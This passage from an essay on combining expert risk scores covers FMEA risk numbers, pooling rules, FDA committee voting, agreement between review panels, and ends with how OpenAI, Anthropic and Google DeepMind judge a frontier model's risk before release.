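| Severe but uncommon | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |

One more point of severity adds 64 to the mild failure's RPN but only 24 to the severe failure's. In general, an extra point on one scale adds the product of the other two scores. A small disagreement about severity therefore matters most for common failures, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to prevent serious harm.

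In the final scores that Gilmore and Rowbottom published for the British lung radiotherapy team, for example, the failure with the highest RPN was coaching a patient's breathing when the patient didn't need it (5 × 8 × 10 = 400). It ranked above a member of staff overriding a failed dose check (9 × 4 × 10 = 360).

The numbers also look more precise than they are. Shebl and colleagues point out that only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and that the next value below 1,000 is 900. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

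Multiplication can be valid for real quantities, such as the yearly frequency and probabilities in the layer of protection analysis, but the RPN misuses it by multiplying labels. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) prints the car industry's criteria for occurrence, in which a score of 5 means a failure rate of about 0.05% and a score of 10 means about 10%. Doubling the score from 5 to 10 therefore represents about a 200-fold increase in the failure rate.

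Maisano and colleagues propose using rankings instead of scores. Each expert ranks the failures separately on severity, occurrence and detectability, and may leave out unfamiliar ones. A statistical model then converts the rankings into a scale based on how consistently the experts place one failure above another. It also estimates the uncertainty, which the usual method ignores. One possible weakness is that the model infers distance from disagreement, so if ten experts all agree that one failure is slightly worse than another, it could place the two too far apart.

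The car industry introduced a simpler replacement in 2019, called *action priority*. A team looks up its three scores in a table that classifies the failure as high, medium or low priority. The team must act on a high-priority failure, should act on a medium one, and can either act on a low one or just monitor it. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detectability. Because the team doesn't multiply the scores, the unequal steps on the scales matter less. However, a small change in a pooled score can still move a failure from one priority to another.

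### Three pooling rules in Ontario

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same scores in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario listed 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. They scored the failures individually, then discussed them, paying most attention to those whose scores had a standard deviation above 3 on any scale. Afterwards, they could revise their scores if they wished.

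Even after the discussion, the physicists found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detectability. Some of the remaining disagreement was surely legitimate, since their centres use different equipment, software and procedures. Unlike five people scoring Tank 912, who are all estimating the same quantity, nine people scoring nine hospitals may each be right about their own. The average of their scores would then not describe any actual hospital.

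Rangel and colleagues pooled the final scores in three ways. Under the older scoring method, a failure counted as high risk if its RPN was in the top quarter of the list or its severity was at least 8. Under the newer method, a failure counted as high risk if its action priority was medium or high.

| Pooling rule | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | High risk by action priority | High risk by the older method |
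| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Mean | Mean | Mean | 8 | 24 |
| Worst case | Highest | Highest | Highest | 38 | 30 |
| Severity-focused | Lowest | Highest | Mean | 7 | 30 |

The same physicists, failures and scores could produce an action-priority list of 7 entries or 38. A hospital with time to deal with ten failures could handle the shorter list, but would have to rank the entries on the longer one again.

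Rangel and colleagues conclude that action priority appeared less affected by variation in the scores. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where the action priority count changes far more than the older method's. The older method is also less steady than its count suggests. The top quarter of the 63 failures would contain about 15 or 16 even if the physicists had scored at random, so only the severity threshold allows the total to change much.

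Action priority does have an advantage when the list changes. The group's list went from 46 failures to 37 and then to 63. Each change moved the boundary of the top quarter, so a failure could become high risk because of what else was on the list. Action priority avoids this problem because it classifies each failure separately. It also took less than half the time to apply.

The worst-case rule can produce a score for a failure that nobody described. Suppose one scorer pictures a severe but rare version of an error (severity 9, occurrence 2, detectability 5) and another pictures a mild but common one (3, 8, 5). Their RPNs are 90 and 120. The worst-case rule combines the severity of the first version with the occurrence of the second, which gives 9 × 8 × 5 = 360. Averaging the scores before multiplying gives 6 × 5 × 5 = 150, which is also higher than either scorer's RPN. The severity-focused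 rule gives 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, which at least corresponds to the severe version.

For their main analysis, Rangel and colleagues chose the severity-focused rule, reasoning that severe failures deserve attention even when they are rare. But when they combined it with action priority, 16 of the 19 failures with a highest severity score of 8 or 9 came out as low priority. One of the 16 was the machine colliding with a patient, which had a severity of 9. The rule paired the highest severity score with the lowest occurrence score, a combination that evidently has a low priority in the look-up table. The older method flagged all 19 through its severity threshold.

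The older list isn't necessarily better. Five of the failures included on severity alone had RPNs below 27, meaning that the scorers thought them both rare and easy to notice. Neither list has been checked against records of actual incidents, and Rangel and colleagues recommend that future studies do this.

They also preferred the severity-focused rule partly because of its results, which included one failure in the high category. A team that compares results before choosing a rule can end up also deciding how long its list will be. It would be safer to choose the rule before anyone scores, then report whether another rule would have changed the decision.

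### Counting votes

Panels that have to answer yes or no usually combine their judgements by voting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult applications to sell new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, the members generally voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. The FDA then changed to simultaneous voting.

The worry was *herding*, in which later voters follow earlier ones. Suppose that a drug is as likely to be good as bad, and that each member's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two members vote yes. The third leans towards no, but if she assumes that both votes reflect independent readings, two readings in favour and one against make it 70% likely that the drug is good, so she votes yes too. Everyone after her can reason the same way. A 12–0 vote might then reflect only two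 people's judgement, and if the drug is bad, there is a 9% chance that both misread the evidence.

Real voters may trust their own judgement more than this. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025) points out that someone who doesn't know when voters start to follow each other may trust a sequential consensus too little or too much.

FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) sets out the new procedure:

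1. The chair encourages a full discussion and asks for every member's views.
2. Members can ask what the question means, and the chair or an official answers before voting starts.
3. Everyone votes at the same time, for example by show of hands or on paper, with no discussion during the vote.
4. Somebody reads the names and votes into the public record.
5. Members can explain their votes, and the committee may vote again on a reworded question.

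This order lets members benefit from discussion but stops them from reacting to each other's final answers. The ballot isn't secret, because the FDA wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how much herding there had been. In their model, about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only 9% of the sequential votes, or about one in a committee of 12, were herd votes, presumably because a willing follower often agrees with the earlier votes anyway. One such vote would seldom change the result, but it could easily turn 11–1 into 12–0 and hide the only dissent.

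*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the change.

Its explanation is mainly about the discussion before the vote. Members who know they won't see each other's votes have more reason to find out what the others think before voting. After the change, speaking time was more equal and members directed more of their questions to each other. The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, measured by how much the words in each transcript varied in meaning. Once the analysis allowed for that range, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

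If this is right, whoever runs a hazard review should tell participants before the discussion that everyone will score privately afterwards. This might improve the discussion, which would matter more than preventing one herd vote in 12.

The recommendations seem to have improved too. A smaller proportion of the drugs that committees recommended after the change were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety warning, even though the committees recommended slightly more drugs. This measure doesn't count good drugs that the committees wrongly rejected.

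The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than these results suggest. All the committees changed their voting method at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) describes the new voting method as part of a series of reforms, which also included proposed limits on members' financial conflicts of interest. Different members might have asked different questions under any voting method. Transcripts that cover more subjects may also come from meetings about more complicated drugs, which would divide a committee anyway.

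Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings with split votes on an FDA heart device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to end up in the minority, whether voting was simultaneous or sequential. Simple herding should have the opposite effect, because late voters who follow the crowd would end up in the majority. Perhaps early speakers won over undecided members during the discussion, leaving later speakers less chance to do so. A chair could at least vary the speaking order from one question to the next.

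A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how sure people are. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (2025) looks at what members of the FDA's cancer drug committee said after they voted, and why some said they found the choice hard. A yes from a member who nearly voted no counts the same as a yes from one who had no doubts, and that difference is lost unless somebody keeps the explanation with the vote.

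### What to keep on record

Five scorers who all say once in 182 years produce the same geometric mean as the five whose scores range from once in 5 years to once in 800. A manager who receives only the pooled score can't tell whether the scorers agreed and have little left to discuss, or disagreed so widely that they should probably send someone to look at the tank.

A useful record for one scenario would fit on half a page. The entries here are invented:

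| Item | Entry for Tank 912 |
| --- | --- |
| Scenario | Petrol overflows during filling and the vapour cloud explodes |
| First scores | Once in 3,000, 1,000, 800, 500 and 5 years |
| Second scores | Once in 800, 500, 500, 200 and 5 years |
| Reasons for changes | "I didn't know the gauge sticks every week" |
| Pooled score | Once in 182 years (geometric mean, chosen before scoring) |
| Dissent | One scorer stays at once in 5 years: "I've never seen anyone test the backup switch" |
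| Next step | Test the switch before the next delivery |

With the individual scores, someone else can also redo the calculation. Rangel and colleagues could compare three pooling rules only because they had kept each physicist's scores on each scale.

A dissenting score needs its own line because a reader may not notice it in a list of numbers. The reason for the dissent matters more than how far the score is from the others. If one reviewer writes, "I've never seen anyone test the backup switch," the company can check the switch. If it is broken, the other four scores were based on a safeguard that didn't work.

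Deciding whether to record names is harder. The FDA publishes them because its committees advise on public decisions and the public should know who said what. In a chemical works, an operator may score more honestly if the plant manager can't see who filled in each form. The facilitator could give each scorer a letter and note only their profession and experience. That would still show, for instance, that all the operators rated an alarm less reliable than the engineers did. If the panel has only one operator, though, everyone will know who filled in that form.

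## Checking whether another panel would agree

A manager can see from the record for Tank 912 how far the five scorers agreed with each other. The manager might also want to know whether five other people, with the same evidence and no contact with the first five, would have reached roughly the same score. If they would have said once in 5 years instead of once in 182, the decision about the tank depends on who happened to be on the panel. The direct way to find out is to ask a second panel. Researchers seem to have tried this more often with hospital records and grant applications than with hazards.

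### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two panels agree, but a high percentage can be misleading. Suppose two panels sort the same 100 scenarios into those that need action and those that don't:

| | Second panel: act | Second panel: don't act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First panel: act | 10 | 10 |
| First panel: don't act | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each panel chose action for only 20 scenarios, so they would often have agreed by luck. Two panels picking 20 scenarios at random would both choose action for 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) and both choose no action for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining 32% the panels achieved:

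kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here 0.38 is a fairer description than 80%, since the panels agreed on only 10 of the 30 scenarios that at least one of them wanted to act on. For ordered bands, weighted kappa counts a disagreement of three bands as worse than a disagreement of one.

The *intraclass correlation*, which Koh and colleagues used for their radiotherapy scores, works better for numbers. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases. The rest comes from some scorers being harsher than others or seeing a particular case differently.

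In *Profiling quality of care*, physicians rated the care described in patients' records from 1 to 6. For high blood pressure, the variance in ratings was 0.75 between patients, 0.15 between reviewers and 0.72 from noise. The intraclass correlation is the variance between patients divided by the total variance, which is 0.75 divided by 1.62, or 0.46. For chronic lung disease, the three variances were 0.30, 0.34 and 0.50, which gives 0.26.

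The physicians disagreed about lung disease roughly as much as they did about the other condition. The variance that did not come from the patients was almost the same, 0.84 against 0.87. The correlation was lower for lung disease because the quality of care varied less from one patient to the next. A hazard panel that scores only its ten worst scenarios will have the same problem, so it should also report the typical gap between scorers, measured in bands.

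### Agreement inside a panel

Suppose two panels of three score the frequency of an explosion at Tank 912. The first panel starts with bands 2, 2 and 4. The supervisor explains why he chose 4, and everyone moves to 4. The second panel has no supervisor and starts with bands 2, 2 and 3. The person who chose 3 can't say exactly why, and moves to 2.

The members of each panel now agree perfectly, and a manager who saw only one panel's result would probably find it reassuring. Yet the panels are two bands apart, a factor of 100, whereas the averages of their first scores were only a third of a band apart. The first panel may well be right, since it learned something the second did not, but the agreement within each panel does not show which one to believe.

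In 2000, Timothy Hofer and colleagues published a test of this with real cases. Thirteen physicians did 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. All the patients had a serious problem that showed up in laboratory results, such as kidney failure or too much potassium in the blood. Working alone, each physician first rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. The physicians then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up any factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

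Hofer and colleagues compared physicians in the same pair, then physicians in different pairs who had reviewed the same record. The figures are reliabilities, where 1 would be perfect:

| Question | Same pair, before talking | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did care cause the problem? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

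Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but hardly any more with other physicians. Hofer and colleagues call this improvement in agreement illusory. If the pairs had mainly found facts that one partner had overlooked, different pairs should have found many of the same facts, and their ratings should have moved closer together.

A hospital would probably use the average of a pair's two ratings, and the table allows a rough estimate of how well that average would match another pair's. If the overall spread of ratings stayed about the same, the estimate is the different-pair figure divided by the mean of 1 and the same-pair figure. For whether care caused the problem, the estimate is 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after. For the quality of care, it is 0.21 before and 0.22 after. Averaging the ratings of two physicians from different pairs, with no discussion, would have given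 0.53 for causation and 0.25 for quality. These differences are small, but they give no sign that discussion made the result more reproducible.

Before they had discussed the record, partners also agreed more than strangers did. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people who work in pairs learn to be consistent with each other. A company that uses the same five people for every review should expect something similar, even if they always score privately first. After two years of meetings, they may all have picked up the same idea of what "band 3" means.

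### Grant panels

Research funders keep the scores that panels of scientists give to grant applications, so there is plenty of data. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and divided them into four panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer research applications and followed NIH procedure. Three reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, and everyone gave a final score.

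Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same 0 and 1 as kappa:

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| The same reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Part of the rise within panels comes from the procedure. The three reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and the other members are expected to stay within that range or tell the panel they are going outside it.

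Two panels gave the same application different final scores, although the three reviewers in each had started with an average of 3.0. In the first panel, the reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that their concerns were serious and that 4 was a very high score. All three changed to 5, and the panel's average was also 5. The other panel finished at 3. Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges in which reviewers explained or challenged a score, and argue that each panel works out its own meaning for the numbers through these exchanges. The official scale allows this because it distinguishes "exceptional" from "outstanding" without defining either.

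It's safer to conclude that discussion failed to bring the panels together than that it drove them apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average reviewer scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. But a panel discussed only applications that had started with good scores, so these 12 had good initial scores in at least two panels, which kept the initial gap small. The gap would probably have grown somewhat if everybody had scored again without talking.

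Other comparisons of two panels give mixed results. In Finland, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reports that those panels agreed on 65% to 69% of decisions, while two panels in a later study agreed on 83%. How good these figures are depends on the success rate. If each panel had funded one application in five, chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, as in the kappa example.

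The largest of these studies is also the most recent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. The intraclass correlation for a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. An average of several reviews is more reliable. If *c* is the figure for one review, the figure for the average of *k* independent reviews is:

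kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With the typical three to five reviews per application, this came to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

Removing all consistent differences in harshness between reviewers would have reduced the disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, which would be hard to change through training. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more things to disagree about. In Bry and colleagues' radiotherapy study, by contrast, one of the two physicists did seem to score more harshly throughout.

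The Marie Curie programme, through which the European Union funds researchers' training and mobility, appears to be an exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals. Three reviewers independently scored each proposal out of 100, then met to agree on a score. The intraclass correlation of the individual scores was 0.67, and the agreed scores correlated at 0.957 with the averages of the individual scores.

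The reliability of 0.67 could be for one rater or for the average of three, but the average seems more likely. The final scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. If single raters had reached 0.67, a typical rater would have been less than 5 points from the proposal's average, but the median distance was 5.4. If 0.67 is for the average of three, the reliability of a single rater would be about 0.40. The average of three would then be only slightly more reliable than the averages in Norway, and much of the apparent exception would disappear.

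After the meetings in Brussels, the agreed score differed from the average by 10 points or more for only 1.5% of proposals. Pina and colleagues had no second panel to compare with, but agreed scores this close to the average are unlikely to be much more reproducible than the average. The funder could probably have used the average for most proposals and held meetings only for those on which reviewers strongly disagreed.

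None of these coefficients can be transferred directly to hazards. The frequency of an overflow has a true value, whereas a grant application has no true score, and anchored bands leave a panel less room to invent its own meaning for a number. Members of a hazard panel also have more to gain from talking, because they often know different facts about the plant, while grant reviewers all read the same document. Severity definitions can still be almost as vague as a grant scale, as Banghart's aerospace practitioners found with "could result in death". A chair's remark or a colleague's confidence also seems likely to sway everyone on a hazard panel, as it does on a grant panel, without affecting other panels.

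### Several teams, one plant

Having several teams analyse the same plant allows the comparison that Chambers and colleagues could not make with 15 different tanks. In one of the benchmark exercises European researchers have organised, the ASSURANCE project of around 2000, seven teams from different countries each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage site. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely. Since the site was the same, the differences must have come from the analysts and their methods, data and assumptions.

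Floris Goerlandt and colleagues argue that making every team in a company use one method would make the results converge without ensuring that they were accurate. Their review, cited by Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, also found significant differences between teams.

Khastgir and colleagues tried a more specific approach, using explicit scoring rules. Car makers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). A table in the international standard ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, has no special requirements, and levels A to D require increasingly strict development and testing.

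Twelve automotive safety practitioners, in three groups of four, rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod ran into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked when it shouldn't have. The groups discussed both events in four rounds of 25 minutes. From the third round, they had a set of written rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as the pod's speed and the time left before a collision. Khastgir and colleagues reshuffled the members after the first and third rounds but left one moderator with each group.

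| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels | A, A and A |

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that the rules reduced variation, but the evidence for this is weak. The groups agreed less in round 3 than in round 2, although they had the same members and only the rules had changed. All three groups reached the same level only once, in round 4, after members had moved between groups and heard each other's arguments, so the groups were no longer independent. Even then, two groups rated the severity of the unexpected braking S1 and the third rated it S2, but their other ratings happened to bring all three to level A.

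The rules may have failed partly because the events were too vague. The severity rule depends on how fast the pod and the pedestrian are moving, so the scenario needs to specify both speeds, but "pod travels into pedestrian" gives neither. Two groups could follow the rule faithfully and still get different answers because they had pictured different collisions, much as members of the British radiotherapy team had pictured different versions of the same failure.

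Rules can also make people agree on a strange answer. If the pod can brake moderately hard and is within 6 metres and one second of hitting something, the controllability rule gives a worse rating below 11 km/h than between 11 and 16 km/h. There may be a reason for this, but the participants were told not to question whether the rules were valid. A group that applied this rule perfectly would have been consistent, but its ratings could still have been wrong.

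### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree, and *validity* is how well they measure what they are supposed to. Two panels that rely on the same bad source, such as the published failure rate in the earlier example, can agree closely and both be wrong. An intraclass correlation calculated from their scores could not distinguish this agreement from agreement based on knowledge of the plant.

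Poor reliability does limit validity, however. If two panels' scores correlate at 0.25 and their errors are unrelated, each panel's scores correlate with the truth at only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25). If the panels share some of their errors, that second correlation is even lower. Bad disagreement between panels therefore shows that the scores are poor, but a company whose panels agree still has to check the scores against something else.

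Shebl and colleagues tried such a check with the two hospital teams that had studied vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and confirmed that both teams had described the main steps of the process correctly. The teams had not foreseen 9 of the 22 reported incidents: the seven omitted doses mentioned earlier and two prescriptions for the wrong route. A hospital consultant who looked at the completed analysis noticed that it also left out other failures, such as not checking for allergies.

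The remaining 13 incidents matched failures on the teams' lists, so Shebl and colleagues could compare the scores. How often staff reported a failure had little relation to how often the teams thought it happened. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days appeared in the incident database as "rare". The staff who reported incidents had also rated each incident's severity and the chance of a repeat. Their ratings correlated with the teams' scores at 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, but neither correlation was statistically significant. With so few cases, there could still be a relationship, and 0.77 would be quite high if it held up in a larger sample.

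Every incident report described no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly scored the severity of the failures they identified between 5 and 7 out of 10. The difference is understandable, because people reporting an incident know how it turned out, whereas a team imagining one may be thinking of the worst that could follow. Both could be right about the same failure if most wrong doses do little harm and a few do a lot.

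Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of frequency. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic search of patients' records. Another study put the figure at 1% for prescribing errors. Suppose that a failure happens once a month, or 36 times in the three years that the database covered. Staff would report it about twice if they reported 6% of cases, and at 1% there would be a 70% chance that they never reported it. A team that had estimated the frequency correctly would then seem to have listed a failure that never happened.

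Incident reports are much better evidence that a hazard list is incomplete than that an event is rare. One genuine report of an omitted dose shows that doses get omitted, however many other cases went unreported. A hazard team can therefore search the site's incident log for missing scenarios, but should be cautious about treating a nearly empty log as a reason to lower a frequency score.

### Asking a second panel

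Two teams could each carry out the whole analysis, with the second checking the first one's assumptions. Khastgir and colleagues mention this approach but reject it as impractical for car makers, who have neither the time nor the staff. A company can get much of the benefit from a sample:

1. Choose about 20 scenarios at random from the finished list. Add the five most severe and any that ended up right next to the cut-off for action, but analyse these separately, because they are not typical.
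2. Find a second panel with a similar mix of jobs, if possible from another shift or site. Nobody on it should have seen the first panel's scores or taken part in its discussion.
3. Give it the evidence, scenario descriptions and scales that the first panel had before it met.
4. Follow the same procedure as before, including the private scores, the discussion, the second scores and the pooling rule.
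5. Compare the two panels' pooled scores from before the discussion, then their pooled scores from after it.

The most useful figures are the typical gap between the panels' scores, in bands, and the number of scenarios on which the panels would have made different decisions. Kappa can also measure agreement on the decisions, and an intraclass correlation can measure agreement on the scores if the scenarios are varied enough. If one panel scores higher on nearly every scenario, the two are probably reading the scale differently, which is easier to fix than gaps in both directions.

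Comparing the two rounds shows what the discussion achieved. If the typical gap between members of each panel falls from one band to a fifth of a band, but the gap between the panels stays at half a band, the members agree more with each other, like Hofer's pairs, but the result is no more reproducible than before. If the gap between panels also shrinks, the discussions probably brought out the same facts in both panels. If it grows, the reason is worth investigating, because one panel may have learned something important that the other didn't.

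Twenty scenarios are enough to spot a serious problem but not to rule one out. If the panels make the same decision on 16 of 20, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they agree on 40 of 50, the range is still 66% to 90%.

The second panel can also test whether the list is complete. Before seeing the first panel's worksheet, its members could go through one node of the plant and list the hazard scenarios themselves. Suppose the first panel found 30 scenarios and the second found 24, with 18 on both lists. The first panel found 18 of the second panel's 24, or 75%. If it found 75% of all the scenarios, there are 40 in total. The two lists together contain 36, so about four are missing from both.

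That estimate is probably too low, because a scenario that is obvious to one panel tends to be obvious to the other, and both may miss one that is hard to think of. Neither of the two teams that Shebl and colleagues studied listed omitted doses. The researchers had reported in an earlier article about the same teams that most failures appeared on only one team's list, so even two similar hospital teams working from the same instructions can identify quite different failures.

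A company without a spare panel could split a panel of ten into two groups of five for the sample and reunite them afterwards. This needs no extra staff, but people who have worked together for years will agree more than strangers would, and they may share an interest in the answer. Khastgir and colleagues point out that car makers always have a financial reason to prefer lower safety levels. A second panel from the same firm has the same reason, so at least some of its members should come from outside the firm.

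When the panels disagree, the company shouldn't assume the second one is right just because it came later. The written reasons may point to a fact that somebody can check before both panels score again. If they don't, the company could average the two results and record the gap with the average, since a third panel might easily have sided with either one.

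## Scoring the risk of an AI model before release

Before a company releases a new AI model, somebody has to judge whether it could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and whether the company's safeguards would stop that. As in scoring the explosion at Tank 912, the outcome is severe and has few precedents, so a handful of people who know the system have to judge the risk, mostly from test results. Scoring an AI model is also harder in one way, because the technology changes so fast. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus about the most capable models to that pace.

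### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company judges a model's risk before release. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the *High* level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model at the *Critical* level could create a new kind of danger.

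The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, they have decided in advance what result would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold.
2. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.
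4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends different conditions.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it.

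The advisory group therefore makes two judgements, one about what the model can do and one about whether the safeguards are good enough. Test results alone don't settle the first, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

The company's leadership appoints the chair and the members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the leadership can go ahead without the group. Members who want another term therefore depend on the people whose release plans they are assessing. Their position is similar to that of a junior member of a HAZOP team, though this doesn't show that any of them defer.

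OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not mention votes or minority opinions. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Under this framework, OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyber attacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Two advisers who each score the chance of "severe harm" could easily disagree because one is thinking of 60 deaths and the other of 6,000.

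Neither framework requires members to record a score before they discuss a model.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, The Free Press Journal). The advisory group seems to have kept its role. OpenAI published a document in November that, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The group may check the decisions at each stage, and it settles disagreements among staff about whether to publish a safety incident.

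It is less clear who does the analysis the group relies on. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original 2023 version set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold.

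Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, partly, it said, to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, provides for Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. It includes sections on how Anthropic selects the reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain.

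Staff at Google DeepMind compare a model with *critical capability levels*, at which it could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added lower levels, which it will track before a model reaches the critical ones. The lower levels cover weapons of mass destruction and *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Under the February 2025 version of Google's framework, general release had to wait until the "appropriate corporate governance body" accepted a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. That phrase doesn't specify who sits on the body or how its members reach agreement.

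Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that Google was also to move 90 risk assessment specialists out of DeepMind in September, into the division that handles public policy and government relations. This separates them somewhat from the people who build Gemini. But their new managers may have their own reasons to prefer one finding over another, so the move changes the conflict of interest without necessarily reducing it.

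### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

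A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown security flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in its August statement. Scorers still have to interpret much of the definition. One person might count ten systems as "many" and another might require a hundred, much as Banghart's aerospace raters could disagree about which failures "could result in death".

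"Cannot rule out" is even harder to interpret, because it can describe almost any degree of belief. Suppose that on 7 August five advisers had privately put the chance that Astra met the definition at 3%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 75%. All five could have signed the statement, and it would have looked unanimous. The 1 September announcement could also have been the same whether their scores then ranged from 85% to 97% or from 40% to 95%. In the first case, the new tests would have largely settled the question. In the second, the company would have changed its verdict while some advisers still had serious doubts.

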